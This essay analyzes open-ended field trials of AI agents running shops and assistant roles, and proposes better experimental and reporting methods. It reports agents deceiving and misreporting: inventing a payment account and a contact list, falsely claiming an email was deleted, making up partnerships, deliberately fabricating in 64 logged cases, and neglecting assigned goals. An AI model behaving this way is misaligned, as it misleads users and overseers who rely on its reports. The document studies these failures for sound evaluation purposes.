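Without such a list, the owner can still watch the debugging assistant work and object when something looks wrong. Several groups have tested agents in roughly this way. They gave the agents money, email accounts or whole computers, set them a broad goal, and looked for failures without using a steady-state hypothesis.

### Four trials in open settings

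Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. An agent nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs, which developed Vending-Bench, ran the shop with Anthropic to see how the benchmark's simulated results would carry over to the real world. A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a later phase with newer models and two more agents, one acting as chief executive and one designing merchandise.

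Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes a group of agents that each had a computer, internet access and a shared chat. Every one to four weeks they received a new goal, such as raising money for charity. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents as personal assistants that ran day and night, and invited other researchers to try to break them.

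Andon Labs has since opened a larger shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent in charge, Luna, was given $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent at each of the company's shops and cafés directs other agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries.

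| Trial | Length | Agents | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | About a month in spring 2025 | One | Office staff bought goods and bargained with the agent. Andon Labs restocked the shop. |
| Project Vend, phase two | Several months in 2025, in three cities | Three | Staff also approved purchases and tried to trick the agents. |
| AI Village | April to December 2025, two to five hours per weekday | Four at first, ten by the end | Visitors chatted with the agents in the first months. Later, the organizers mostly just set goals and stepped in when agents got stuck. |
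| *Agents of Chaos* | Two weeks in early 2026 | Six | Twenty researchers tested the agents, and people started most of the agents' actions. |
| Andon Market | Since April 2026 | A lead agent with sub-agents | Employees work in the shop. Andon Labs is their legal employer. |

### What made each behavior a failure

Lost money was the easiest failure to recognize, because the shop agents had instructions to make a profit. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and buying a large batch of them caused the steepest drop in the shop's value. It also ignored a customer who offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. The missed $85 profit doesn't appear in any account as a loss, but Anthropic's staff counted this as a failure because a human manager would have taken the offer.

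A false statement is also easy to recognize if there is a record to check it against. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. In the AI Village, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents believed the list existed and lost more than eight hours as a result. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Ash reported that it had deleted a confidential email. It had only wiped its own email program, and its owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website.

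In other failures, agents disobeyed an instruction. GPT-5 and o3 sometimes neglected the goals the Village's organizers had set and worked on spreadsheets for weeks instead. An agent can also follow its instructions and still cause complaints. When the organizers asked for acts of kindness over the holidays, the agents sent strangers thank-you emails, which some recipients regarded as spam.

Recognizing a failure sometimes took specialist knowledge. In phase two of Project Vend, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and the chief-executive agent were ready to agree, but dropped the plan when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. If nobody who knew the law had read the chat, Anthropic might have reported the contract as a sign of business sense.

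The investigators had standards to judge the agents by, even without a baseline of normal behavior. The profit goal was a declared target. The ban on onion contracts works like an invariant, except that nobody thought to apply it until an agent was about to break it. The main advantage of an open-ended trial over a chaos experiment or a set of fixed rules is that people can recognize a kind of harm they hadn't listed beforehand. The onion contract would not have shown up in a count of sales, and few shop owners would have written a rule about it.

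The disadvantage is that people can apply different standards to the same events. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, criticizes Luna for making false statements about the shop, surveilling employees and trying to hire someone in Afghanistan. The database labels this summary as AI-generated, so the judgment may need checking too. One of the shop's employees gave a much milder view in Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI*, describing the work as the easiest job he'd ever had and his manager as "a damn near non-entity."

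They also disagree about Luna's decision to fire an employee. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna first had to be reminded of its own rules, and that people reviewed the decision. Andon Labs saw nothing illegal or unethical in the firing because the shop had stated its policy clearly. An observer could count the firing as a correct use of the policy or as a failure to remember it, and nobody had decided beforehand which mattered.

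### Why the causes remain uncertain

Project Vend's best-known failure began on March 31, 2025, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then decided that it had all been an April Fool's joke and went back to work.

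Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered this. It mentions that the setup had misled the agent in some ways, such as by telling it that it was using email when its messages went through Slack, an office chat program. But that was probably true all month, so it doesn't explain why the trouble started that afternoon. With a saved copy from the day before, experimenters could have rerun the afternoon to see how often the confusion returned.

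Improvements are just as hard to explain. The shop did much better in phase two, but Anthropic had changed the model, the instructions and the tools, and had added the chief executive agent. With that agent in place, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but customers had also begun to tire of haggling. The chief executive also tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic thinks that making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering helped a lot, and that the chief executive may have done more harm than good. This is plausible, but comparing the two phases can't separate the effects of these changes.

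The AI Village had a similar problem when its organizers repeated the charity goal in 2026 with newer models. The first attempt raised about $2,000, and the second raised less. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes this partly to the absence of people in the chat and partly to the fading novelty of a fundraiser run by AI. It also says the agents performed more impressively than the year before. That may be true, but someone who had chosen money raised as the measure in advance would have had to report a decline.

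An agent's own history can also cause a failure. During a competition to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept notes on repeated errors and came to expect that the next failed click would be another bug, though it was often clicking in the wrong place. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have developed the same habit, but the Village had only one copy of each model.

Open-ended work still allows a comparison. In one Village goal, agents competed to play the most games in a week. They announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others copied them. When the organizers repeated the goal without shared information, the agents stayed with whatever game they had tried first. This is reasonable evidence that the chat caused the copying, although Tekofsky doesn't say how many times the organizers repeated the goal.

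Anthropic's *Project Deal* compared two setups from the start. Employees told agents what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents bargained in four parallel marketplaces. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* explains, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran each setup twice to reduce the role of chance. Even so, the 186 deals ForkLog reports are not independent, because once an agent buys a bicycle, no other agent in that marketplace can buy it.

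### How often a reported failure happens

Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that certain failures exist, not to estimate how common they are. One example, such as Ash's false report about the email, is enough to show that a failure exists.

A single example gives very little information about frequency. Suppose episodes like the one with the blue blazer occur independently and at a constant rate. If an experimenter sees one in a month, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.025 to 5.6 per month, or from once every 40 months to more than once a week. Even this range assumes that the experimenter would have reported a month with no episode. If people mostly publish the months in which something strange happened, the true rate could be even lower.

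A count from a large log can also mislead. The Village's organizers searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700 summaries, in which an agent said it would make something up and then did. The search wasn't designed to find false claims made without a stated intent to deceive, which Tekofsky reports agents often made, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents made false claims. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote their work, and most contained invented claims, for example about partnerships with charities.

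Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which they demonstrated a problem and five in which the agents didn't behave as the team had expected. This doesn't mean that agents fail 11 times out of 16, because the eleven cases are a selection and the team acknowledges that it didn't document every unsuccessful attempt.

The number of reported failures also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic noticed that its employees were testing Claudius less as the shop became a normal part of office life, so it gave the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get things for free. If Anthropic had only counted reports from its own office, the agent would have seemed to become more reliable as employees tested it less.

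### From a runaway conversation to a controlled test

An observation from an open-ended trial can still start a proper experiment. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues did part of this work by making the observation and building several scenarios. The exact definition, numerical prediction and control group below are proposals that go beyond their study.

The original team observed two agents repeatedly answering each other's messages. Their owner panicked and shut down one of them, Flux. The team later found that a person had been stepping in every few messages to prompt the agents to write more, so they hadn't been in an endless loop.

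The team then set out to test whether agents could be drawn into "resource-consuming infinite loops", which is only a partly precise description of the failure. No experiment can last long enough to show that a loop is infinite, and the paper doesn't define how much resource use is too much. A more precise description would be that two agents are still exchanging messages 24 hours after the last message from a person. Someone could check this in the log, and the original incident would not have met this description.

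**3. Repeatable scenario (partly done).** The team made four attempts, with a different task each time:

- Ash had to watch its files until nothing changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
- Ash had to update a file and also check whether the file was out of date. It started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the setup was complete.
- Ash had to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, but sorted this out after about six minutes and ended the conversation.
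- Ash and Flux each had to answer the other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

The fourth task is the best one to repeat. The paper reports one trial of it, with agents that carried memories from their earlier work. To repeat it, an experimenter would save both agents' states and start every trial from that point, with the same opening question and no further messages from people.

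It isn't clear that the agents failed in the fourth attempt. They had instructions to answer every message, and nobody had told them when to stop. They also produced a procedure for coordinating their work. They used only about 6,700 tokens a day, and their total was around a four-hundredth of what a typical run of Vending-Bench used. Shapira and colleagues count the attempt as a waste because someone other than the owner started it at the owner's expense. They also say that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing, which is hard to reconcile with their own account of the first, where the agent stopped sensibly.

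The more useful question is whether agents keep talking because of the instruction or because they are bad at ending a conversation. An experimenter could predict that after 24 hours, at least half of the pairs with the instruction and at most one in ten of the pairs without it will still be talking.

**5. Controlled comparison (proposed).** Twenty pairs of agents start from the saved state and receive the same opening question. Ten randomly chosen pairs are also instructed to answer every message. If none of the other ten pairs is still talking after a day, the difference is significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test only if at least five of the instructed pairs are still talking. At the reported rate of token use, the twenty pairs would use about 133,000 tokens in total, so the test would be easy to repeat with more pairs.

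If only the pairs with the instruction continue, the remedy is to give such instructions an end point. If both groups continue, the result is more worrying, because any conversation between agents could run on for days. If neither group continues, the nine-day exchange probably depended on something the scenario left out, such as other messages on the server.

The pairs without the instruction would also provide a normal rate at which conversations end, which the original trial lacked. An experimenter could then inject a realistic fault taken from the third attempt, in which Flux became confused because the chat software made Flux's own messages look like another agent's. The steady-state hypothesis would be that just as many conversations end within a day with the fault as without it. The trial would then be a chaos experiment, but only for one behavior that someone happened to notice.

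### Safeguards for exploratory work

Most open-ended trials will never go through all five steps, so it matters how people record and report them. The first requirement is a complete record, which covers more than the agents' messages. *Agents of Chaos* misread its first loop because it overlooked what a person was doing. Ash's log alone would have shown a successful deletion, so the record should also include the state of the mailbox. It should include changes to the setup as well. Anthropic says there was no clean break between the two phases of Project Vend because it kept adjusting the system, and a dated list of adjustments would help others judge which ones mattered.

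The report should also cover uneventful periods. For a shop, this could be the number of conversations, orders and days without a problem. For a trial in which people try to break an agent, it should include every attempt and how long the testers spent on it. Without these figures, readers can't tell a failure that happened once in ten attempts from one that happened once in a thousand. The figures are especially important from a company such as Andon Labs, which says in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it deploys agents to expose safety problems and so could easily leave out uneventful weeks.

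Independent reviewers can show how much a judgment depends on the person making it. Suppose two people each read the same 100 stretches of an agent's log and each mark ten as failures, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 stretches, which sounds good. But two people who each marked ten at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

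κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. With a kappa of 0.44, the reviewers should discuss what they mean by a failure before anyone publishes a count of failures. Outsiders can review a trial if its logs are public. Shapira and colleagues published their agents' chat conversations, and the Village lets visitors read its agents' chats and memories. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists guest posts about the Village, including one on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But guest authors write about what interests them, so their posts can't replace reviewers who all read the same randomly chosen material.

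Finally, reviewers can write their criteria before they read the logs, though this seems to defeat the purpose of an open-ended trial, which is to find harms that nobody listed. As a compromise, they can read a random half of the days and note anything that troubles them. They then turn these notes into written criteria, such as "the agent tells a customer about an agreement that doesn't exist", and count how often these are met in the other half, which nobody has read. This lets reviewers find harms they didn't expect, without letting them adjust the criteria to fit the days they count.

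The count applies only to that agent in that period. The two halves also share a history, so a false belief that entered the agent's memory in the first week can produce failures in both. To find out whether other agents would fail the same way, someone has to run the trial again.
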